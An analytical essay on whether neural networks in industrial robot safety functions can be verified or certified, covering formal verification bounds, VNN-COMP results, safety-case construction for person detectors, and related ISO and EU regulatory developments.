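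## The view that safe behaviour can be proved without listing states

The upper bound on a detector's failure probability stays above zero however many trials it completes without failure, but a proof can cover every case without testing each one. For example, a short argument proves that x² is never negative for any real number x. Supporters of formal verification want similar proofs that a neural network's output is safe for every input in a given set. If they can get them, the impossibility of listing a robot's inputs is not by itself a reason to settle for a statistical claim.

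The idea follows Dijkstra's advice to use a device's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Engineers can't interpret a network's weights, but they have all of them, and the arithmetic is simple. A computer can therefore calculate what the network does to a whole set of inputs at once.

### Bounds for a network with two units

Take a very small network with inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1:

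y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU is the usual name for a unit that passes on a positive value and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose that y is a velocity, that negative values point towards the worker, and that the arm is safe if y is at least −0.6. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the lowest and highest value of each part in turn:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
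| 2a − b | −1 | 2 |
| ReLU(2a − b) | 0 | 2 |
| a + b − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | −1 | 2 |

The true range of y is −0.5 to 2, so the safety claim is true, but the interval bounds don't prove it. y could reach −1 only if the second unit output 1 while the first output 0. The second unit outputs 1 only when a and b are both 1, and then the first also outputs 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units having the same inputs.

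Splitting the problem into cases recovers it:

- If a is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs at most 0.5 and the first at least 0, so y ≥ −0.5.
- If a is at least 0.5 and the second unit outputs zero, then y = ReLU(2a − b), which is never negative.
- If a is at least 0.5 and the second unit is active, the first is active too, because 2a is at least 1 and b is at most 1. Then y = (2a − b) − (a + b − 1) = a − 2b + 1, which is at least 0.5 − 2 + 1, or −0.5.

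These three cases cover the whole square, which contains infinitely many inputs, and the claim holds in each.

Tighter bounds reduce the amount of splitting. Many current verifiers replace each unit with straight lines above and below it. On this square, ReLU(a + b − 1) is at most (a + b)/2, and ReLU(2a − b) is at least α(2a − b) for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = ¼, the terms in a cancel, leaving y ≥ −¾b, so y ≥ −0.75. This bound is tighter than −1, but the proof still needs a split. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that verifiers tune these slopes automatically and calculate the bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

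A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. An incomplete verifier computes bounds and returns "proved" if they are tight enough, or "unknown" if they are too loose. Given enough time, a complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. For the false claim y ≥ −0.4, it would find an input such as a = 0.5 and b = 1. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, and the method is practical only because one good bound often settles many of them at once.

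### From aircraft advisories to image networks

The classic test uses ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked the networks with Reluplex, a complete verifier that adapted the simplex method of linear programming (unrelated to the Simplex architecture). Some checks took days and some never finished.

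Those networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The verifiers proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The competition has grown too. The 2025 round had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems between them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of these, or 94%. A selection of its results shows how much the difficulty varies:

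| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Up to 1.8 million | Up to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers, moving camera | Up to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
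| Safety certificates for control | Up to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

VGG-16 was the largest network, with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But the claims about it concern small changes to particular photographs, affecting anywhere from one pixel to every pixel, while the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of speeds, distances and angles. The difficulty of a proof depends on the size of the input set and the type of network as well as the number of weights.

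The transformer results are the worrying ones for robotics, because vision-language-action models are built from transformers. The organisers' transformers have only two or three layers, and the team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even with networks this small, the winner left more than a third of the problems unsolved. OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, 50 times as many as VGG-16 and roughly 90,000 times as many as these transformers.

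Makers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but this makes the network less accurate. One network in the competition, trained this way on a standard set of small photographs, classifies 83.5% of them correctly. For 66.0%, a verifier can prove that the answer stays right when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255, or 0.8% of the brightness range. When the training aims at changes of 8/255, the two figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

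### Following the robot through time

A proof about one run of the network isn't yet a proof about the robot, because each command changes the state from which the next one starts. Verifiers handle this with closed-loop reachability. In the form that Akinwande and colleagues use, the next state is

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state, F describes how the machine moves by itself, u(x) is the network's command, B describes how the command acts on the machine, ε is a disturbance within known limits, and δ is the time step. The verifier begins with a set of starting states, X₀. It bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in X₀, then bounds the states those commands could lead to, to get X₁. It repeats this for X₂, X₃ and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no real trajectory can reach one within the time covered.

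Such a proof covers a fixed number of steps, and the bin-picking arm takes 72,000 an hour. But if a later set lies entirely inside X₀, the same argument applies again from there, so the proof holds indefinitely.

The sets grow, which makes safety difficult to prove. Suppose a network steers the gripper back to a line at 2 cm/s for every centimetre of error. Each 50 ms step removes a tenth of the error, so a gripper that starts within 10 cm of the line is within 1.2 cm after one second. If the same motion is bounded with intervals, the position starts between −10 and 10 cm and the command moves the gripper by between −1 and 1 cm, so the range after one step is −11 to 11 cm. After one second, or 20 steps, the range is −67 to 67 cm. It grows because the interval calculation ignores the command's dependence on the position, and so includes cases where a gripper already 10 cm too far right moves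 further right.

Akinwande and colleagues divide the remedies into two kinds. One computes sets forward step by step, which is fast but loses too much precision. The other describes the machine and the network together as one large optimisation problem, which keeps the link between position and command but doesn't scale to large networks. Their own program, CLIPPER, is meant to combine both advantages by tracking that link across time steps and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. They report a significant improvement on earlier tools but still call scalability the central obstacle, because the best solvers don't yet handle the networks and motion of real autonomous machines.

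### Results on robot arms

Most of the useful set calculations for robot arms leave out the network. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Holmes and colleagues in 2020 calculated in advance the sets that each joint could reach, then combined them while the arm was moving to rule out collisions. A 2025 extension by Michaux and colleagues allows for uncertainty about the arm's mass and other dynamics. Lunardi and colleagues observe that safety methods for arms often exploit the particular features of arms, such as their chain of joints and their ability to brake, instead of general tools.

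A six-joint arm has six angles and six speeds, so its state has 12 dimensions, and a grid with only ten values for each would have a trillion cells. Their own experiments therefore used learned approximations of a safe set, a set of states that the arm can always avoid leaving. In simulation, their controllers broke fewer constraints than existing methods did, and one of them also ran on a real arm.

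This doesn't prove that the arm is safe. The usual guarantee fails if the learned set is even slightly wrong, and one of the main ways to certify such a set requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of units in the network. Lunardi and colleagues address part of the problem by weakening the conditions on the set. The state may leave the set as long as it can return within a limited number of steps. They suspect that such sets are easier to certify but haven't shown it in general.

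### Nobody can write down every image of a person

The main objection is that to prove a detector never misses a person, someone has to give the verifier the set of all images that contain one, and nobody knows how to define that set in terms of pixels. Faster computers would help with the other problems, but not with this one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that people can express among the current challenges of neural network verification, along with scalability.

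The region people can write down is a small one around a single photograph. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image may change by at most one brightness level out of 255, the region contains up to 3^150,528 images, or about 10^71,820, which is too many for any test campaign to cover. But to a human eye they all show the same worker in the same pose, and a photograph of a worker taken tomorrow will not be among them.

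The statistical notation from earlier makes the problem precise. If S is the set of inputs for which someone has proved the detector correct, then

p ≤ P_D(x ∉ S)

The failure probability is at most the chance that real use produces an input outside S. When S consists of tiny regions around a few thousand photographs, that chance is practically 1, so the bound is worthless. I think the image results in the competition should be read this way. These proofs are hard to get, but they put almost no limit on how often a detector fails in a factory.

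The competition's nearest equivalent to a person detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one of its boxes still finds the object after any small change to the pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 cases. Another set of problems covers moving cameras, but its example is a turn of 0.00025° or a movement of 0.01 mm, which a camera on the wrist of the bin-picking arm would cover in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

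Some researchers replace the pixels with a generator, a second network that produces images from a few numbers. One of the competition's controllers steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The verifier receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and the generator turns these into the image. With four inputs instead of thousands, nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs hold for every image that the generator can produce. Only real images can show whether a camera will ever record something the generator can't produce, so statistical evidence is still needed.

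In robotics papers, "guarantee" can also mean something much weaker. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, offer an "execution guarantee" for policies that work from camera images. They estimate the region around the training demonstrations where the goal is visible and its image is similar to those the policy was trained on, and a recovery controller keeps the arm inside that region. The mathematics of staying inside a region is sound, but the region itself is estimated from synthetic views and a familiarity score. The guarantee is also only that the policy does as well as it can. On a real arm in a clean scene, the recovery controller raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to about 86%, a useful gain that still leaves about one failure in seven.

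### Proving a small network behind a trusted measurement

One reply is to keep images out of the proof. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers from other equipment instead of images, so "the other aircraft is close" can be defined in terms of those numbers. In the robot cell, the laser scanner could supply the distance to the nearest person, and the encoders the arm's position and speed. A small network would choose how fast the arm may move, and a verifier could check it against the separation formula over the full range of distances. Measurement errors are easy to include. If the scanner is accurate to 5 cm, the verifier checks every distance within 5 cm of each reading.

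Here S can be the whole operating range, so P_D(x ∉ S) can be very small. A conventional program can also check each reading against the limits of S and stop the arm if the reading is outside them, whereas nobody can write an equivalent check for "this image contains a person".

The weakness of this reply is that it leaves the network little to do. The separation formula already gives a safe speed without learning, and the task that does need learning, finding a graspable part in a heap, needs the camera. The reply works best for networks that replace a slow calculation or a large table. If a learned model replaces the scanner, the proof has the same gap as a filter that relies on learned perception.

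### Proving the filter and leaving the policy alone

The other reply is that nobody will verify a vision-language-action model soon, but engineers can prove a property of the safety filter instead. As with Simplex, the proof covers any command the policy might send, so it holds whatever the policy's size.

The filter still needs a rule that separates safe states from unsafe ones. An engineer can derive it by hand for simple machines, and a network can learn it for others. In the competition's set of safety certificates, each network must never label a forbidden state safe, and the machine must be able to stay among the states labelled safe. Both conditions must hold over a whole bounded state space. The verifiers proved this for six networks and found counterexamples for the other six. The set includes both fine-tuned certificates and ones straight from training, so the even split may mean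 that the fine-tuning worked. The state spaces in these examples have at most six dimensions, while that of a six-joint arm has twelve.

Another option is to check the current state as the robot runs instead of proving a theorem about every state. Lunardi and colleagues describe methods that simulate a backup manoeuvre before each command and allow the command only if the backup would still bring the machine to a known safe state. Römer and colleagues' filter works on a similar principle. This seems to be the most practical form of the argument for industrial arms today, but it needs enough computing power to finish each check on time, and the filter still needs the person's position.

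### What a proof adds to a safety case

A proof shows that the failure probability is zero within the set of situations it covers, whereas n trials without a failure show only that it is probably below about 3/n. More importantly, a proof doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs. A proof that covered crouching workers would hold however often people crouched. It would also hold for all 1,000 arms in a fleet, however similar their surroundings, and for any situation in its set that is too rare to appear in tests.

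It makes retraining cheaper as well. A retrained model needs a new proof just as it needs new test hours, but the proof can be much quicker. Checking all 186 ACAS Xu problems again takes six hours at most, even if every one of them runs to its time limit. If a check fails, the engineer may get an exact input that breaks the rule, which is more useful for repairs than a failure rate. (A search for such inputs without any attempt at proof is called falsification. As Manganaris and colleagues point out, finding none of them guarantees nothing.)

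A safety case still has to justify trusting the verifier, which is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its makers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A clean record in the competition doesn't prove that a tool is sound, however, because the organisers treat a "proved" answer as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. This may be a real advance, but the team that proposed those problems had removed the cases with known counterexamples, and warned that the set might therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers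 on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would let a safety assessor rely on a short checker instead of a large verifier.

Some of the assumptions lie outside the software. Rounding on the computer that runs the network may make its arithmetic differ slightly from the proof's, and the equations for the arm may not match the real arm. If the brakes wear, for example, a theorem that assumes good brakes is still valid but no longer applies to that robot.

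## The view that a learned model can itself perform a safety function

A laser scanner can protect people without a learned model, but it can't distinguish a worker from a pallet, so the arm has to stop for both. Supporters of learned perception argue that only a trained model can make this distinction when pallets, trolleys and people all move through a changing workspace. They want engineers to let such a model control when the arm stops, as long as a disciplined argument shows that it will rarely be wrong.

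### What it costs to stop for pallets

Suppose a mobile robot delivers a pallet to the bin-picking cell ten times an hour, and each delivery blocks the scanner's field for 20 seconds. The arm stands still for 200 seconds an hour, or 5.6% of the time. The usual remedy is muting, in which extra sensors recognise the arriving pallet and the safety controller ignores part of the scanner's field until the pallet has passed. Muting works when every pallet has the same shape and takes the same route. Someone has to move the sensors when the layout changes. A person who walks in beside a pallet may also go undetected.

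*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls traditional sensors "semantically blind". Such sensors can't tell a qualified operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous action, and they also stop the arm unnecessarily.

NVIDIA goes further and claims that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots leave their cages, which is an exaggeration for an arm bolted to the floor. A scanner that stops the arm for a pallet still protects the worker, so the argument for a camera in this cell is mainly about output. It becomes an argument about safety if the scanner misses something, such as a person leaning over its field, or if frequent stops tempt people to switch the scanner off.

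### Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for a learned model. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team collects evidence and writes the part of the argument that the evidence supports. After a bad result, the team may return to an earlier stage.

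Suppose a camera and a learned model that detects people replace the laser scanner. The top claim of the safety case is that the arm stops before contact whenever a person enters its zone.

In the scoping stage, the team describes the cell and decides what the detector must contribute. This cell is indoors, the people are working adults, and they enter about ten times an hour. The detector has to report anyone who comes within the protective distance of 1.09 m, early enough for the whole system to react within 0.1 s.

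In the requirements stage, the team turns this into testable numbers. PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for the whole chain, and in the earlier example the safety controller and the drives accounted for 4 × 10⁻⁷. If hardware faults in the camera and the edge module account for another 2 × 10⁻⁷ (an invented figure), 4 × 10⁻⁷ remains for missed people. At ten entries an hour, the detector may miss at most 4 people in 100 million.

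IEC 61508 doesn't require this sum, because it doesn't assign a rate to systematic failures such as misses. A maker could leave misses out and rely on a careful development process, as engineers do for the speed limiter. But the detector has no complete specification or readable code, and without a figure for misses, its safety case would have little evidence to use instead.

The data stage has requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For completeness, the team might list 6 postures, 10 kinds of clothing, 5 lighting conditions and 4 degrees of obstruction, which make 1,200 combinations, or 60,000 entries at 50 per combination. Accuracy matters because people usually label the images. If they miss a half-hidden worker, the test will count the detector as correct when it misses the worker too. The team therefore needs a separate record of where people were, for example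 from tags worn during the test.

In the learning stage, the team trains the model and records its own choices, including the confidence threshold for reporting a person. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. If the detector wrongly reports a person in one of every 10,000 images of an empty floor, the arm stops unnecessarily about seven times an hour. Waiting for a second image to confirm the first would prevent many of these stops, but a person would walk another 8 cm during the wait.

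Testers who didn't develop the model then verify it on data that the developers never saw. By the rule of three, they need 75 million entries without a miss, and recording that many would take 1,000 cells 312 days. The 60,000 entries in the data plan would show only that the detector misses at most 1 person in 20,000. That could still mean one miss every 2,000 hours, which is 500 times the limit for PL d.

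In the deployment stage, engineers install the model on the real edge module, check that it behaves as it did in the tests, and monitor it in use.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the people and conditions in the cell | Counts for each combination of conditions, and an audit of the labels | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The detector misses at most 4 people in 100 million | 75 million entries without a miss | The number and variety of entries |
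| The system reacts within 0.1 s | Worst-case timing on the edge module, with a deadline in the safety controller | Delays that never occurred in testing |
| A hardware fault stops the arm | Component failure rates, self-tests and a second channel | Faults that affect both channels |

### Late answers and broken hardware

Engineers can support the claim about response time by conventional means. In the worst case, a person crosses the boundary just after the camera has taken an image, and the next image comes 50 ms later. If that image takes 15 ms to reach the edge module, the model takes 25 ms to run, and the safety controller takes 10 ms to respond, the total is exactly 0.1 s. An occasional extra delay of 150 ms would let the person and the arm come 0.39 m closer together.

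The safety controller can prevent this by stopping the arm if no new result arrives in time. It also has to check that the result is based on a new image, because a camera that keeps sending an old picture of an empty floor would otherwise appear to be working. A counter or changing watermark in each image lets the controller detect repeated images. Late results then delay production but don't put anyone at risk.

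Engineers can deal with hardware faults as they do in any safety controller, using failure rates and self-tests, and a module with built-in safety hardware makes this easier. A second channel also helps, because a fault in one computer will usually make the two channels' outputs differ. But if both channels run the same model on the same image, they will miss the same person and both report that the zone is empty.

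The claim about missed people is therefore the weakest, because supporting it would take more than a thousand times as many test entries as an already thorough data plan would provide. The other claims need careful but familiar engineering.

### Letting the model cancel a stop

The claim is easier to support if the maker keeps the scanner. The scanner detects every object, and the safety controller stops the arm unless the model identifies the object as a pallet and the delivery system reports that a pallet is due. With ten 20-second deliveries an hour, the model can cancel a stop only 5.6% of the time.

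If people enter at random, an average of 0.56 people an hour arrive during a delivery. The scanner, safety controller and drives use up 7 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted failure rate, which leaves 3 × 10⁻⁷ for stops that the model wrongly cancels. Ignoring faults in the new hardware, the model can therefore be allowed to mistake about 5 people in 10 million for a pallet. The testers now need about 5.6 million entries instead of 75 million.

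The saving depends on people arriving independently of the pallets. If a worker walks in to unload every delivery, far more people enter when the model can cancel the stop, and they stand beside an object it has correctly identified as a pallet. The test entries would then have to include many such workers.

### A prototype on two edge boards

Huang and colleagues built a person-detection system on two low-cost computer boards, each of which independently runs every step from camera to stop signal. The boards exchange regular signals to show they are working, and if one fails, the other keeps protecting people while the failed board restarts. The software converts each detected person's position in the image into a distance from the robot, then stops the robot, slows it or lets it run at full speed. Huang and colleagues present this as a practical path toward category 3 and PL d, but do not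 claim to have reached either.

They also used a large language model during design to turn the text of ISO 13849 into a rule that the boards could check. The rule requires a distance of at least

v_max × T_stop + d_offset

where v_max is the greatest speed at which the person and the robot could approach each other and T_stop is the delay before the stop signal. The last term allows for braking, and they suggest 1.5 times the robot's braking distance.

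With the figures for the bin-picking cell, the rule gives 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.15, or about 0.49 m. But the person and the arm together cover 0.89 m before the arm stops, even with no allowance for measurement errors. The rule leaves out the distance the person walks while the arm brakes. An engineer could fix this with a larger offset, and Huang and colleagues do require engineering verification of the extracted rules.

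### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. According to its introduction, there is little guidance on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems. It covers several problems that also arise in the example cell, such as the lack of a specification in advance and the limits of test coverage.

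TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The roles, or usage levels, are as follows, with examples from a robot cell:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically | A person detector that stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A model that helps to diagnose worn brakes |
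| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with or without automatic decisions | A language model that proposes safety rules for engineers to check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on safety | A bin-picking model that affects how often the guard has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect | A model that counts finished parts |

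AI technology falls into three classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods that would establish them. In Class III, those standards aren't enough, and engineers can't identify such properties and methods.

The person detector is at level A1 and belongs in Class II at best. Its supporters can list the properties it needs and a method for each, as in the safety case above. A sceptic could reply that a method requiring 75 million entries isn't available in practice, and put the detector in Class III.

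TR 5469 also covers ways to reduce the risk, including a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, as in the Simplex architecture, and redundant components that differ in design. An annex examines how far the software requirements of IEC 61508 apply to AI.

### The specification that will follow it

A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is preparing a more demanding document, the technical specification TS 22440. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, outlines the planned guidance on AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

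Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. It can change a good deal before publication, so a maker can't yet rely on it as an agreed way to justify a person detector.

NVIDIA says it holds the convenorship, the leading role, for both TS 22440 and IEC 61508. These committees work by consensus, so one company can't write the rules alone, but NVIDIA supplies AI hardware for safety functions and has an obvious interest in how the documents turn out.

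### NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint

In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines its IGX Thor module with a safety operating system and reference designs for developers. One of these designs, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, uses cameras mounted around the worksite, which can see a worker whom the arm hides from the robot's own sensors. AI software finds people in the images, and safety logic changes what the robot does in response. The blueprint is open source, and NVIDIA says it lets robots work alongside people more efficiently.

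The word "certified" applies to less of this than a quick reading might suggest:

| Element | Status according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Halos Core, the operating system | Certified to automotive safety standards; the robot versions are in early access |
| Development processes and tools | Assessed by the German certifiers TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland |
| The module's separate safety processor | "SIL 3 capable" |
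| Outside-In Safety Blueprint | An open-source reference design |
| Robotics middleware | Available, but not yet for safety applications |
| Agility's person detection | Agility is building the module and operating system into it |

"SIL 3 capable" means that a developer can use the processor in a SIL 3 function if everything else in the function also qualifies. NVIDIA groups the blueprint with its "certified building blocks", but the certification it specifies is for the operating system. That certificate covers how reliably the operating system runs programs, including the detector. It doesn't cover whether the detector recognises people, so a detector that runs without fault can still miss someone in grey overalls.

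NVIDIA names Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, as the adopter. Agility is using the module and operating system in its own detection system, so it has adopted the platform but not necessarily the blueprint. It is also joining NVIDIA's inspection laboratory, though membership doesn't certify a member's products. The laboratory has 43 members, 23 of them in robotics and four in both robotics and vehicles.

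NVIDIA supports its claims with figures that include 18,000 engineering years, more than 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and over 22,000 safety monitors. These describe the effort behind the platform and its checks for hardware faults. They don't include the rate at which the blueprint fails to detect people, which doesn't seem to be public. A buyer would have to measure that rate to complete the safety case above.

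### Omron's case against AI in safety functions

Some in the industry do not accept that AI belongs in safety functions. Omron's white paper *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* concludes that companies should use AI only for production. Omron is a Japanese maker of robots and safety equipment, and one of the paper's authors, Josep Plassa, sits on international committees for machine and robot safety.

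Omron first argues that nobody can tell whether an AI system is working normally or has failed. In a conventional two-channel system, engineers can detect a fault by checking whether both channels give the same output for the same input. Two AI systems may give different outputs even when neither is faulty, and faults in a neural network's hidden layers are hard to find. Omron therefore holds that AI can't count as a safety-related part of a control system, because engineers must evaluate such parts as deterministic.

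This objection is fair for models that use random numbers or keep learning in service, but it doesn't apply to most frozen detectors. Two copies of a frozen model on identical hardware should give the same answer to the same image, so comparing them reveals many hardware faults. Agreement is harder to use as evidence in a safety case, because if one copy misses an object, the other will miss it too.

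Omron's argument about failure rates is stronger. Functional safety assumes that the probability of failure stays constant during a component's useful life. An AI system's probability of error changes with its inputs, and nobody can guarantee that the factory will keep supplying inputs like the training data. Omron therefore regards accuracy on a set of test images as a single sample at one point in time.

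Conventional sensors also depend on their surroundings, but engineers usually know how. Dirt on a laser scanner's window weakens its signal, so the scanner can measure the dirt and stop the arm. Nobody has a complete list of the changes that make a person detector less reliable. A maker can answer Omron only by stating the conditions under which the measured rate holds and detecting when those conditions are no longer met.

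### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

Critics also cite IEC 61508. The software part of the 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a design technique, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a "not recommended" rating from SIL 2 upwards. PL d corresponds to SIL 2, so on a quick reading the standard rules out the person detector.

The standard's entry on AI covers only software that uses AI to predict or correct faults in a running system, and it was written before deep learning became the usual way to find people in images. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. The entry shows that the committee distrusted AI in safety software, but it gives little guidance about a frozen person detector. A third edition of the standard has been in preparation.

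### European law from January 2027

The European Union will require third-party assessment of some learned safety functions from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Part A of the regulation's first annex lists six categories of higher-risk products. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that third-party assessment is compulsory for all six.

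Two of the categories concern machine learning. One is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other is machinery with such a system built in, where the assessment covers only that system. If a robot maker builds a self-evolving person detector into an arm, a notified body (a government-designated independent assessor) has to examine the detector but not the rest of the arm.

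The Machinery Regulation also sets technical requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A separate safety controller is probably the easiest way to meet the limit on movement for the bin-picking arm.

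### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The Machinery Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". If the term covers only models that keep learning after sale, it leaves out almost every detector a robot maker would want to use. If it also covers behaviour a model acquired during training, it includes all of them.

Intertek (2025) takes the broad view that the risks come from learned behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place, and that frozen neural networks in safety functions therefore need the stricter assessment. Intertek sells assessment and AI assurance services, so it would gain from this reading.

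The text of the law gives some support to each side. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" seems to favour the narrow reading. Manufacturers also have to consider hazards that they can foresee, when they sell the machine, "as an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, and that wording fits a machine that changes after the sale. The purpose of Part A seems to favour the broad reading. The law puts a high-risk category in Part A if, among other reasons, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods of risk assessment are uncertain, and both of these reasons apply to a frozen person detector. (A harmonised standard is one that the EU has officially listed, so a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.)

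The consequences depend on how the maker sells the detector. Part B of the same annex includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they use machine learning. According to the European Commission's draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), makers of Part B products may declare compliance themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they too need a notified body.

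| How the detector reaches the market | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the robot by its maker | Notified body, for the detector only | Apparently no compulsory third party |

The last cell follows from the definitions. A safety component is by definition a product placed on the market independently, so a built-in detector doesn't qualify, and industrial robots themselves appear in neither part of the annex. For a detector sold separately, the dispute matters less at present. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Machinery Regulation yet. The maker will therefore probably need a notified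 body on either reading.

The Commission's guide may narrow the disagreement but can't settle it, because it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the machinery expert group endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. The draft on AI safety functions wasn't among them, because the editors hadn't fully agreed on it. A maker who plans to build a frozen detector into a robot would be prudent to talk to a notified body now.

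### What moved from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety function faced both the technical rules for machinery and those for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) entered into force on 27 July and removed most of the overlap by moving machinery to a section of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly.

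The Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned, and points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the EU has harmonised AI standards for machinery, makers may use those listed under the AI Act.

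The new requirements will apply to high-risk AI, which normally means a safety component in a product that must undergo third-party assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" will therefore matter again in 2028. If a built-in frozen detector does not need third-party assessment, it may also be exempt from the data and accuracy requirements that the Commission is about to write.

The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation doesn't count as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The bin-picking model is outside the definition if the scanner and the safety controller protect the worker whatever target the model sends. The exemption doesn't apply if an integrator relies on the model for safety, for instance to justify a higher speed limit.

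### ISO 10218 is listed under the old directive

IBF Solutions reports that the new edition of ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A robot that follows the standard is presumed to meet the directive's requirements that the standard covers. The directive lapses on 20 January 2027, four and a half months after the listing.

Robots placed on the market before then may stay there if they comply with the directive, and type-examination certificates issued under the directive remain valid until they expire. But a product that must also meet new requirements may need a supplementary certificate, which can cover AI safety alone.

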